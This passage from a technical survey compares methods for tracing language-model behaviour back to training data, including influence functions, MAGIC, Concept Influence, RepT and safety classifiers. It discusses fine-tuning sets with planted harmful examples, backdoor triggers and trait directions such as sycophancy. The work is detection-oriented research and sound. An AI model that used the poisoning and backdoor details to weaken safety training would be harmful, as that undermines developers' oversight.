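| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

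Part of the gap arises because the other methods estimate average effects over seeds, while the tests used a fixed seed. The tests therefore show that MAGIC is much better at explaining one particular model, but not how much better it would be at predicting the average over new runs.

They also removed random groups rather than single examples, but this is less of a limitation than it seems. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for additive predictions, the correlation over random subsets of a fixed size equals the correlation over individual scores. If the true effects also add up when 1% of the data is missing, an LDS of 0.97 means that MAGIC's scores for single examples are about as accurate as its predictions for groups.

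Where effects do not add up, an exact derivative doesn't help. MAGIC gives interchangeable near-copies scores near zero, just as leave-one-out retraining does.

The largest model in these studies had 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues started from a model whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude hazardous biology, fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text, and scored every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The run took about 1,000 steps at their batch size. This confirms that the scores can identify an important group of tokens in a run of that length, but it doesn't test the ranking within the group. They also did not compare MAGIC with a method that uses less compute.

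### Serving many queries at once

MAGIC's backward pass starts from the gradient of one measurement, but that measurement can be a sum. An auditor who wants each example's total influence on 500 bad answers can add up the 500 losses and run the backward pass once. Ranking the examples separately for each answer would take 500 backward passes, or the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by running the backward pass on a limited number of weighted combinations of the queries. Their method, SPELL, chooses combinations that capture the main directions in which the query gradients differ, and is designed to give all the queries equal importance. It then approximates each query's list of scores as a mixture of the lists measured for the combinations. Finding the mixture takes one extra forward pass of differentiation per combination.

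They fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages from simple stories and traced 500 queries. The scores below are for removing a random 1% of the passages.

| Backward passes | SPELL | Random combinations | Separate queries, chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Computing all 500 separately gave an LDS of 0.995. SPELL therefore loses much of the accuracy that makes unrolling attractive, and 50 backward passes still take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs. It makes sense for ranking examples individually for each of hundreds of outputs. For a handful of outputs, or for a single total over many outputs, the exact computation is feasible and more accurate.

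### Where long runs break the method

The derivative can be exact and still predict retraining badly. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. The models learned to multiply and then add, and the researchers tested whether they could add and then multiply, an order missing from the training data. They scored blocks of 512 tokens, giving positive scores to harmful blocks, whose removal lowers the test loss.

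The backward vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step over the full 30,518 steps of the smaller model's training. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, far too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 44.7% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Clipping the vector whenever it grew too large made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. With 12 retrained subsets for each seed, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

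Lee and colleagues then computed attributions only for short windows of training. They continued training from a saved checkpoint on new blocks, scored them, and retrained from the same checkpoint with a random 1% of the blocks removed.

| Model | Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
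| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Both shorter windows and larger batches gave better results, and the experiments do not fully separate the two effects. On six of these windows, MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99, while a simple gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Differentiating through even 100 steps therefore improves the score substantially.

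*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* helps to explain why length matters. In it, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed single examples from single training steps, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the results with the predictions of two unrolling methods. They divide the errors into three kinds:

- **A formula that does not match the training run.** Several methods assume plain gradient descent although the model was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Under AdamW, removing an example also changes the running averages, which affect the size and direction of later steps.
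- **The straight-line approximation.** Its error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the example.
- **Rounding and non-deterministic hardware.** These errors were small.

Correcting the optimiser mismatch helped in every setting. For Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, the rank correlation with the true single-example effects rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest, a twelfth of the highest. For GPT-2, the corrected method's correlation was 0.73 to 0.84. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which already differentiates through the real optimiser. MAGIC uses the same straight-line approximation, so it should also lose accuracy at high learning rates and over long runs.

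### What carries over to another run

Even within windows where MAGIC predicted retraining well, its rankings of individual blocks applied only to the run used to compute them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks under different batch sizes, optimisers or damping, the rankings correlated at −0.01 to 0.09. Across seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

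The patterns by type of data were more stable. The arithmetic data came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal descriptions and code. The table shows how often blocks of each type fell in the most helpful and most harmful 5%, relative to their share of the data. These figures are for the 152-million-parameter model as it began to solve test problems, except for the last column, which comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained for eight passes with three seeds.

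| Type of data | Among the most helpful | Among the most harmful | Test problems solved after deletion, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples | 2.6 times | 2.4 times | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.1 times | 2.2 times | 126 |
| Code | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 139 |
| Verbal descriptions | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 144 |
| Web text | 0.2 times | 0.2 times | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

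Worked examples were common among both the highest and lowest scores, so a high score for one of them is little evidence of whether the type as a whole helps. Deleting them all prevented the model from learning the task, probably partly because they are the only type written in the same format as the test. Deleting web text appeared to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data.

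### Short fine-tuning runs

A fine-tuning run of 369 steps is unlikely to overflow, since growth of 0.5% per step would multiply the backward vector by only about six. It is less certain that the scores would be accurate, because MAGIC had already failed at 200 steps in one of the small models. But Lee and colleagues measured that failure just as the model was acquiring a new skill, when its behaviour may be unusually sensitive to small changes. Their closest equivalent to fine-tuning was an arithmetic phase after pretraining on other text, where windows of 25 to 100 steps scored at least 0.99. Results for Gemma-2B and GPT-2 were also close to 1, so short runs that start from a pretrained model look like the best case for unrolling. A developer can check the accuracy of the scores for a particular run by retraining with the same seed after removing each of a few dozen random subsets of the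 data.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, tested MAGIC with several seeds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 59 steps on 236 documents, half of them passages that animal-welfare advocates had added to Wikipedia and half unrelated Wikipedia text. With each of five data orders, MAGIC ranked the five removed subsets perfectly. The ten documents with the most influence on animal-welfare questions were always the advocates' passages, as expected, since none of the others were about animal welfare. One passage reached the top ten in four of the five runs and several others did so in three, whereas a passage picked at random from the advocates' 118 would be expected there less than once in five runs. Single-document rankings can therefore partly carry over between runs when the run is short and the dataset small.

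Someone cleaning data for a new run still needs to average over seeds. The highest correlation that Lee and colleagues found between rankings from different seeds was 0.08. At that level, a ranking from one run would correlate at about 0.28 with the ranking by average effect. For a single query, raising the 0.28 to 0.9 would take about 50 seeds, or as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, whereas explaining the model that has already misbehaved takes only one backward pass.

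## Can attribution be aimed at a behaviour instead of a single answer?

MAGIC and influence functions usually trace the loss on one piece of text, but auditors more often want to know about a tendency, such as whether a model flatters its users or refuses dangerous requests. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of ordinary and extreme opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, which related more to the answer's incidental details than to its violence.

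### Averaging over many answers

The simplest remedy is to let $\phi$ be the average loss over many texts that show the same behaviour. This also averages their gradients, which preserves the part they share and tends to cancel the parts specific to each text. If the specific part of each gradient is five times as long as the shared part, averaging over 300 unrelated texts shrinks it to about 0.3 times the length of the shared part.

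In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour of abstaining. Their query was the average over 300 responses that decline to answer an unanswerable question, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One of the examples predicted to encourage abstention was a refusal to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which resembles the query much more in meaning than in wording.

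The scores found related examples but were not good at predicting the effect of removing them. Luo and colleagues deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking and retrained with the same data order. Abstention did not reliably move in the predicted direction, and doubling the weight of the same examples worked no better. Keeping the prompts and rewriting the responses did work. They repeated the experiment for refusal of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The model trained on unchanged data scored 0.841.

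| Examples changed | After deletion | After rewriting the responses to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.825 | 0.416 |
| Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.825 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.806 | 0.631 |

The ranking therefore found prompts where a different response would change the model's behaviour, but an auditor could not have used it to predict the effect of deleting examples. This may be partly because the remaining 97.5% of the data probably contained many examples that taught the same thing.

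### Subtracting what is common to all text

An average also keeps features that the texts share for other reasons, such as punctuation and common words. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they traced toxic language. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by their average influence on toxic completions, and retrained without the highest-ranked documents. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

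Their method, IF-GUIDE, makes two changes to the score. It subtracts the average gradient for harmless completions, and it scores every token separately:

$$S_{ij} = \big(\nabla\phi_{\text{toxic}} - \nabla\phi_{\text{safe}}\big)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ are average losses on the two kinds of completion, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on token $j$ of document $i$. A positive score means the token supports toxic completions more than harmless ones. The method then selects tokens in the top 1% of scores, along with their immediate neighbours. It starts with the documents where the top-scoring tokens are densest and stops when it has selected 2% of the dataset.

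IF-GUIDE keeps these tokens in the training data but reverses the sign of their loss, so that training makes them less probable. For a model with a billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%. Removing every text that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it only to 36%. But IF-GUIDE also raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. When Coalson and colleagues used the method to fine-tune existing models instead, toxicity fell by a similar factor and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

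The comparison with the classifier doesn't isolate the value of the influence scores, because the classifier method only removed text while the influence method trained against it. A fairer test would penalise the tokens that a classifier selects.

### Replacing the answer with a direction

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, instead measures the trait inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these activations. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced such directions for character traits in 2025 and called them persona vectors.

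Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activations at a chosen layer on a text $x$, and $v$ the direction. The measurement is now

$$f_v(x;\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

which is large when the model's internal state on $x$ points along the trait. This changes smoothly with the parameters, so it can take the place of the loss in an influence function:

$$\tau_i^{v} = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

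With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, a positive score means the example strengthens the trait. Only the query's gradient changes, while the training gradients, the inverse Hessian and the amount of computation stay the same.

The method still needs a text $x$ on which to measure the activation. Kowal and colleagues sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, had a judge model grade them for the trait, and averaged the gradients over the five worst. For the question about revenge, Concept Influence returned training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

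### From an influence function to a dot product

Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, but a series of simplifications yields a much faster method. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations on $x$ with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the query's gradient is $J(x)^\top v$. For the parameters that can affect this layer, the training gradient is $J(z_i)^\top \nabla_a \ell(z_i)$, where $\nabla_a \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.

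Replacing the Hessian with the identity gives

$$-\,v^\top J(x)\,J(z_i)^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z_i)$$

and discards the effect of the other training examples. The product $J(x)J(z_i)^\top$ describes how a parameter change made for the training text alters the activations on the query text. Replacing it with the identity as well leaves

$$-\,v^\top \nabla_a \ell(z_i)$$

This step removes the query text by making the very strong assumption that training shifts the activations identically on every text.

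The next step is informal. The negative gradient $-\nabla_a\ell$ points towards activations that would make the training response $y_i$ more probable. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the difference between the activations on that response and those on the response $y_i'$ that the model itself would give to the same prompt:

$$v^\top\big[a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\big]$$

This is projection difference, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues had proposed in their work on persona vectors. It needs no gradients, but the model must generate an answer to every training prompt. Leaving out the generated answer gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(x_i,y_i)$, which takes one pass per example.

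The model's own answer matters when it already shows the trait. Suppose one of the garden centre's responses has a projection of 3.0 on a direction for careless reassurance, where the model's own answer would have had 2.8. Another response has a projection of 2.0, where the model's own answer would have had 0.4. The vector filter ranks the first response higher. Projection difference gives them 0.2 and 1.6, so it ranks the second higher. This is more sensible because training on something the model already does changes little.

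On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured running times of 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, 1,161 for influence functions, 142 for projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as the first two methods, which use gradients. Their times don't include computing the inverse Hessian.

### Ranking, filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture for one pass with LoRA, and a judge model graded the resulting models from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They then ranked the training examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained.

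Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Concept Influence did better than influence functions throughout. Both methods used the same sampled answers as queries, so the gain comes from the direction and not from averaging.

Training on the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could produce a model much more "evil" than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of around 10 for such a subset and about 1 for the whole dataset. The subset's higher share of bad examples could explain part of this difference, since half of the full set was benign and a good ranking puts few benign examples at the top. But they also found that some bad examples produced more misalignment than others.

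A dataset in which half the examples are bad is an easier test than Paulo and colleagues' career advice dataset, in which all of them are bad. A method can do well on the half-bad dataset just by telling bad examples from benign ones, without ranking the bad ones correctly.

The faster methods were competitive where the training data resembled the trait. Projection difference worked best for sycophancy in Qwen after training on opinions or medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest it did so because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting the model's own answers helped. The vector filter worked well on Llama.

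Both were much less reliable on the maths errors. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference did worse than the gradient-based methods. In one of the maths examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solution doubles 48 instead of halving it. Nothing in that text suggests malice, so its activations need not point along an "evil" direction, even if training on many such solutions moves the model that way. The assumption that activations shift identically on every text is least plausible for examples like this.

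The scores fell into two groups, one from influence functions and the other from Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. The methods in the second group mostly agreed with one another better than the two faster ones, projection difference and the vector filter, agreed with influence functions. Concept Influence and influence functions differ only in the query, but their scores had correlations of just 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

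Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, 2 to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of instruction following from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same 67 on instruction following and an "evil" score of 0.8. All three "evil" scores are close to the bottom of a 100-point scale. Smaller training sets generally gave lower trait scores in this experiment, so the comparison with the full dataset can't show how much the ranking contributed.

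The direction $v$ can be found without a human description of a trait. In another experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a small story-writing model to produce hostile text after a trigger. They compared its internal features before and after this training, picked out new ones without using any knowledge of the trigger, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking.

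### Refusal as a set of weights

A single direction can say that an example strengthened refusal, but not which kinds of request it affected. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the direction with a small model of the behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features people can often label, and kept 75 features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts. A regression then predicts how strongly Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tends to refuse each prompt:

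$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

$X$ holds the features of several thousand prompts, and $Y$ holds the log probability that the response to each prompt begins with "I can't". For each of 200 training pairs, Habibi and colleagues took one gradient step from the original model, measured the changes in $X$ and $Y$, and calculated the resulting change in the 75 weights $W$.

One pair, which taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also made the model more likely to refuse requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and more likely to comply with questions about copyright permission. The overall loss would not reveal these side effects.

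The explanations are no more reliable than the regression, which is weak. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted 69.6% of the model's decisions correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common decision. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it predicted 63.9% correctly, a larger improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model without the pairs whose main effect fell on unintended features. On 200 test prompts, removing these pairs automatically raised the share of correct decisions from 79.5% to 80.0%. When people reviewed the flagged pairs first, the share rose to 84.0%, a gain of nine prompts. Habibi and colleagues used one seed and did not test removing the same number of pairs at random. The original model, before fine-tuning, had scored higher still, at 85.0%, because it refused fewer harmless requests.

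### The model's own answers as the query

Concept Influence uses texts that the fine-tuned model wrote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that this is better than using reference answers from elsewhere. A reference answer in an unfamiliar style has a high loss, and lowering that loss may require a large change in the parameters, but influence functions are valid only for small changes.

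There is a complication. If the query is the average log probability of answers $y$ that the model samples, its expected gradient is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Wang, Li and colleagues present this as evidence that such queries stay close to the current model. But it also means that unweighted samples contain no signal on average. The signal has to come from grading. With a grade $r(y)$ of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the same sum becomes

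$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)]$$

which is the gradient of the average grade. Grading sampled answers therefore makes it possible to trace a behaviour directly, without a loss as a stand-in. If the grade is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, $\phi$ is the rate of sycophancy itself.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on capabilities such as mathematics and coding. They took two models with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on a large dataset, scored the examples in that dataset with dot products of compressed gradients, and trained the models further on the highest-scoring 10%. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

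| Data for further training | Olmo3-7B-Instruct-SFT | OpenR1-Distill-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.17 | 57.23 |
| Random 10% | 38.88 | 57.40 |
| Top 10%, reference answers as query | 38.73 | 57.85 |
| Top 10%, own answers, all weighted +1 | 38.86 | 57.75 |
| Top 10%, own answers, weighted by correctness | 40.12 | 58.66 |

With equal weights, the selection was no better than random for the first model and only slightly better for the second, roughly as expected from the zero gradient. Grading improved results by about one point. This gain came from adding more training on good examples, so it is only indirect evidence about removing examples or about safety traits.

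DRIFT also corrects for gradient length, because examples with unusually large gradients can get high scores whatever they contain. One broken training example, whose response was only a placeholder, ranked in the top 0.004% of the dataset. Scaling gradients to unit length, as LESS does, lowered it only to the top 1.7%. Wang, Li and colleagues instead estimated from the data how scores grow with gradient length and removed that trend, which lowered the example to the top 25%.

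A model's own answers are a poor source of queries when the behaviour is rare. Coalson and colleagues first used a model's completions as queries for toxicity, but too few were toxic and those were too similar, so they switched to a published collection of toxic text. If one answer in a thousand is sycophantic, 10,000 samples would yield about ten to trace.

### Whether the direction captures the trait

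The results of Concept Influence and its faster relatives depend heavily on the direction $v$, which researchers can build in several ways for the same trait. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three directions for giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. The first came from comparing two stages of a model's training, and the second from pairs of replies in a single model. The third used the same kind of pairs with a sentence added, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." Adding the third direction to the model's activations changed its behaviour the most and kept its text the most coherent. An auditor could find a dataset ranking based on one of the weaker directions just as plausible.

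The name of a trait can also cover several behaviours. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophantic agreement and flattery have separate directions, so a direction built from flattering replies could miss the examples that train a model to abandon correct answers. Conversely, a direction can capture more than the intended trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, in which case a filter for one trait would also change the scores of examples that contain refusals.

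A sensible precaution is to build the direction twice, from different material. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this before projecting the data from every stage of training onto a sycophancy direction. It also helps to check that adding the direction to the activations changes behaviour, but this doesn't prove that a particular dataset, such as the wrong maths solutions, affects behaviour through that direction.

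### Scores that ignore the rest of the dataset

Projection difference and the vector filter use activations from the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it first. But they don't estimate the effect of removing an example. An example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it the dataset contains, the learning rate, or the number of passes over the data. The vector filter would also give the poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues the same scores with or without the clean lists, even though the poisoned lists changed the model's behaviour only when the clean lists were present.

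Luo and colleagues compared influence scores with projections. They found a direction for unanswerable questions and selected the examples that projected furthest along it. Examples from both ends of their influence ranking also had higher projections than average, though not the highest. When they rewrote the responses to answer the question, both selections had similarly large effects on abstention. When they rewrote the responses to abstain instead, the examples chosen by projection had much less effect, probably because many of them already contained an abstention.

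## Do the methods find harmful examples planted in a fine-tuning set?

Luo and colleagues tested their scores by changing the data and retraining, which is slow. A faster test is to plant bad examples in a fine-tuning set, prompt the trained model until it misbehaves, and check whether a method ranks the planted examples first. Such tests are easy to score, but they assume that the planted examples caused the behaviour and the other examples did not.

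### Twenty harmful examples among 250

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues ran an early version of this test, with discouraging results for influence functions. They added 20 harmful requests with compliant answers to between 20 and about 240 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA for up to 50 passes. Even when only 8% of the examples were harmful, both models went from refusing nearly every harmful test request to complying with about 90% of them.

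For each harmful answer, the researchers ranked the training examples with three influence methods and with representation similarity. In this test, representation similarity compared the final layer's activations at the last token. For Llama-2, the table shows how often a harmful example ranked first and what share of the 20 harmful examples ranked in the top 20.

| Method | First place, 50% harmful | Top 20, 50% harmful | First place, 8% harmful | Top 20, 8% harmful |
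| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 50% | 50% | 8% | 8% |
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 65.5% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 58.8% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 51.3% |

At the lower share of harmful examples, the dot product and LiSSA ranked one first far less often than chance would predict, probably because a few ordinary examples with very large gradients came first for almost every query. For an answer about insider trading, both methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

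Representation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but it found only half of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and 16% for Mistral. A developer who deleted the 20 top-ranked examples for one Llama-2 query would have left about ten harmful ones in the data. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with only ten harmful examples, although they used no other data.

The influence methods did well on some easier tasks. When the training set contained arithmetic problems written from ten templates, the methods ranked a problem from the right template first at least 94% of the time. They also found the right kind of poisoned example in 72% to 82% of cases when the data contained one backdoor trigger, but in only 16% to 43% when it contained five.

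### Three explanations for the failure

Li, Zhao and colleagues first blame the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that it has curvature in only a few directions, so that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

and the calculation reduces to a gradient dot product. But their derivation uses a series that converges only if the curvature is smaller than $\lambda$, and low rank doesn't guarantee that. In a direction with a curvature of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct factor is 0.91, while the approximation gives 10. There may be few such directions, but training gradients tend to lie in them.

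They also ran LiSSA for only ten iterations, probably too few for its results to differ much from the dot product's. In a later test by Yu and colleagues, EK-FAC found 59% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 7% for a dot product of the same gradients.

Their second explanation is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. When they scored the data at a series of checkpoints, the influence methods had poor and unstable accuracy, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. The accuracy of DataInf and the dot product rose and fell together, so the problem probably lay in the gradients that both use. Long training could cause this, because a memorised example has almost no gradient.

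The third explanation is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data changed attack success by 91 points, while fine-tuning it on benign data changed it by 0.2 points, even though both moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13. This is weak evidence against influence functions because they depend on the direction of a parameter change as well as its size, and two changes of the same size can have opposite effects on the query's loss.

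### Tracing activations instead of parameters

The same team built its next method on activations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each example by two vectors from one layer of the model. The first, $H$, is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The second, $g$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors:

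$$\cos\big([H_{\text{train}},\, g_{\text{train}}],\; [H_{\text{query}},\, g_{\text{query}}]\big)$$

$H$ reflects the request, while $g$ shows how the activation would have to change to make the given response more likely. Two examples with the same prompt have the same $H$, so only $g$ can separate a refusal from a compliant answer. The method is called representation gradient tracing, or RepT.

The fine-tuning set contained 250 harmful examples planted among 4,750 ordinary ones. The table gives the range of results across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on this set.

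| Method | Harmful examples in the top 10 | Harmful examples in the top 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RepT | 99–100% | 97–99% |
| LESS | 90–98% | 24–29% |
| Influence function | 0–4% | 10–23% |
| DataInf | 0–4% | 3–12% |
| Random ranking | 5% | 5% |

LESS probably beat the other two gradient-based methods because it corrects for the larger gradients of short responses.

RepT is also fast because it doesn't compute parameter gradients. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, it took 0.43 hours, while LESS took 140. With LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56. RepT also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, where 98.5% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful.

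These planted examples were unusually uniform. In a second test, every poisoned prompt began with the letters "TY" and every poisoned response contained an insult. RepT found practically all of them, but a text search for "TY" would have found them too, once somebody suspected that trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not retrain the models without the examples RepT selected, so their results show that RepT recognises a planted type of example very well, but not that its scores predict the effect of removing examples.

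### Refusals and safety classifiers

Real safety data contains refusals as well as harmful answers, and the two share much of their vocabulary. In the benchmark *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution methods confuse them. They hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, repeating the test with three collections of unsafe data. In a harder version, they also added 66 to 121 safe examples, such as refusals of harmful requests.

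The attribution methods were compared with safety classifiers, models trained to flag harmful text. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three collections.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Representation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
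| Representation similarity, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| LESS, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Refusals barely affected the classifiers but sharply lowered every attribution score. This is a serious failure for the gradient-based methods, because training on a refusal should make a harmful answer less likely, and an accurate influence score would therefore rank refusals near the bottom. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the methods respond to similar style even when the intent differs.

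WildGuard, the best classifier, may have had a small advantage because its developers also published one of the three unsafe collections. It did well on two of them but scored only about 0.55 on the third, which came from real conversations with a chatbot.

The choice of query mattered even more than the refusals. The scores in the table used held-out unsafe answers as queries. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers instead, LESS fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.002 on one collection, no better than a random ranking. This doesn't always happen, since Kowal and colleagues got useful rankings from a model's own answers. But an investigator usually starts with an answer the model gave, so they should check that the method works with such queries.

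### Better detection did not mean safer models

Using the data without refusals, Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the worst safety grade, averaged here over the three test sets.

| Examples removed | Detection score | Worst-graded responses |
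| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 62% |
| Top 30 by representation similarity | 0.99 | 61% |
| Top 30 by WildGuard | 0.83 | 57% |
| Top 30 by LESS | 0.63 | 50% |
| All unsafe examples | – | 50% |

Ranking the methods by the effect of deleting the examples they select reverses their order by detection score. Representation similarity found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet deleting its top 30 made little difference. LESS was much worse at finding them, but deleting its selections had more effect. On average, it also produced the safest versions of the two smaller models.

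The differences are uncertain because the tests were small. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 10 to 30 prompts, with five responses to each. On one test set, removing 30 examples chosen by LESS lowered the rate to 22.7%, while removing all 97 unsafe examples lowered it only to 32.0%. It is hard to see why removing fewer unsafe examples would help more, so gaps of about ten points may be due to chance.

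LESS took 9 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 24 for fine-tuning it. EK-FAC took 12 hours on Llama-3.2-1B, three times as long as the fine-tuning, and Jiao and colleagues could not run it on the larger model.

### One fact in many documents

Finding the source of a fact is a different task, because all the documents may be of the same kind. Yu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-4B invented functions for the first task of their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, released in October 2026. The main experiments used 50 functions, each of which always returns a fixed value, with between 1 and 50 differently worded documents per function. The query is an unfinished sentence, such as "The output of f(67) is", and none of these documents contains that phrasing.

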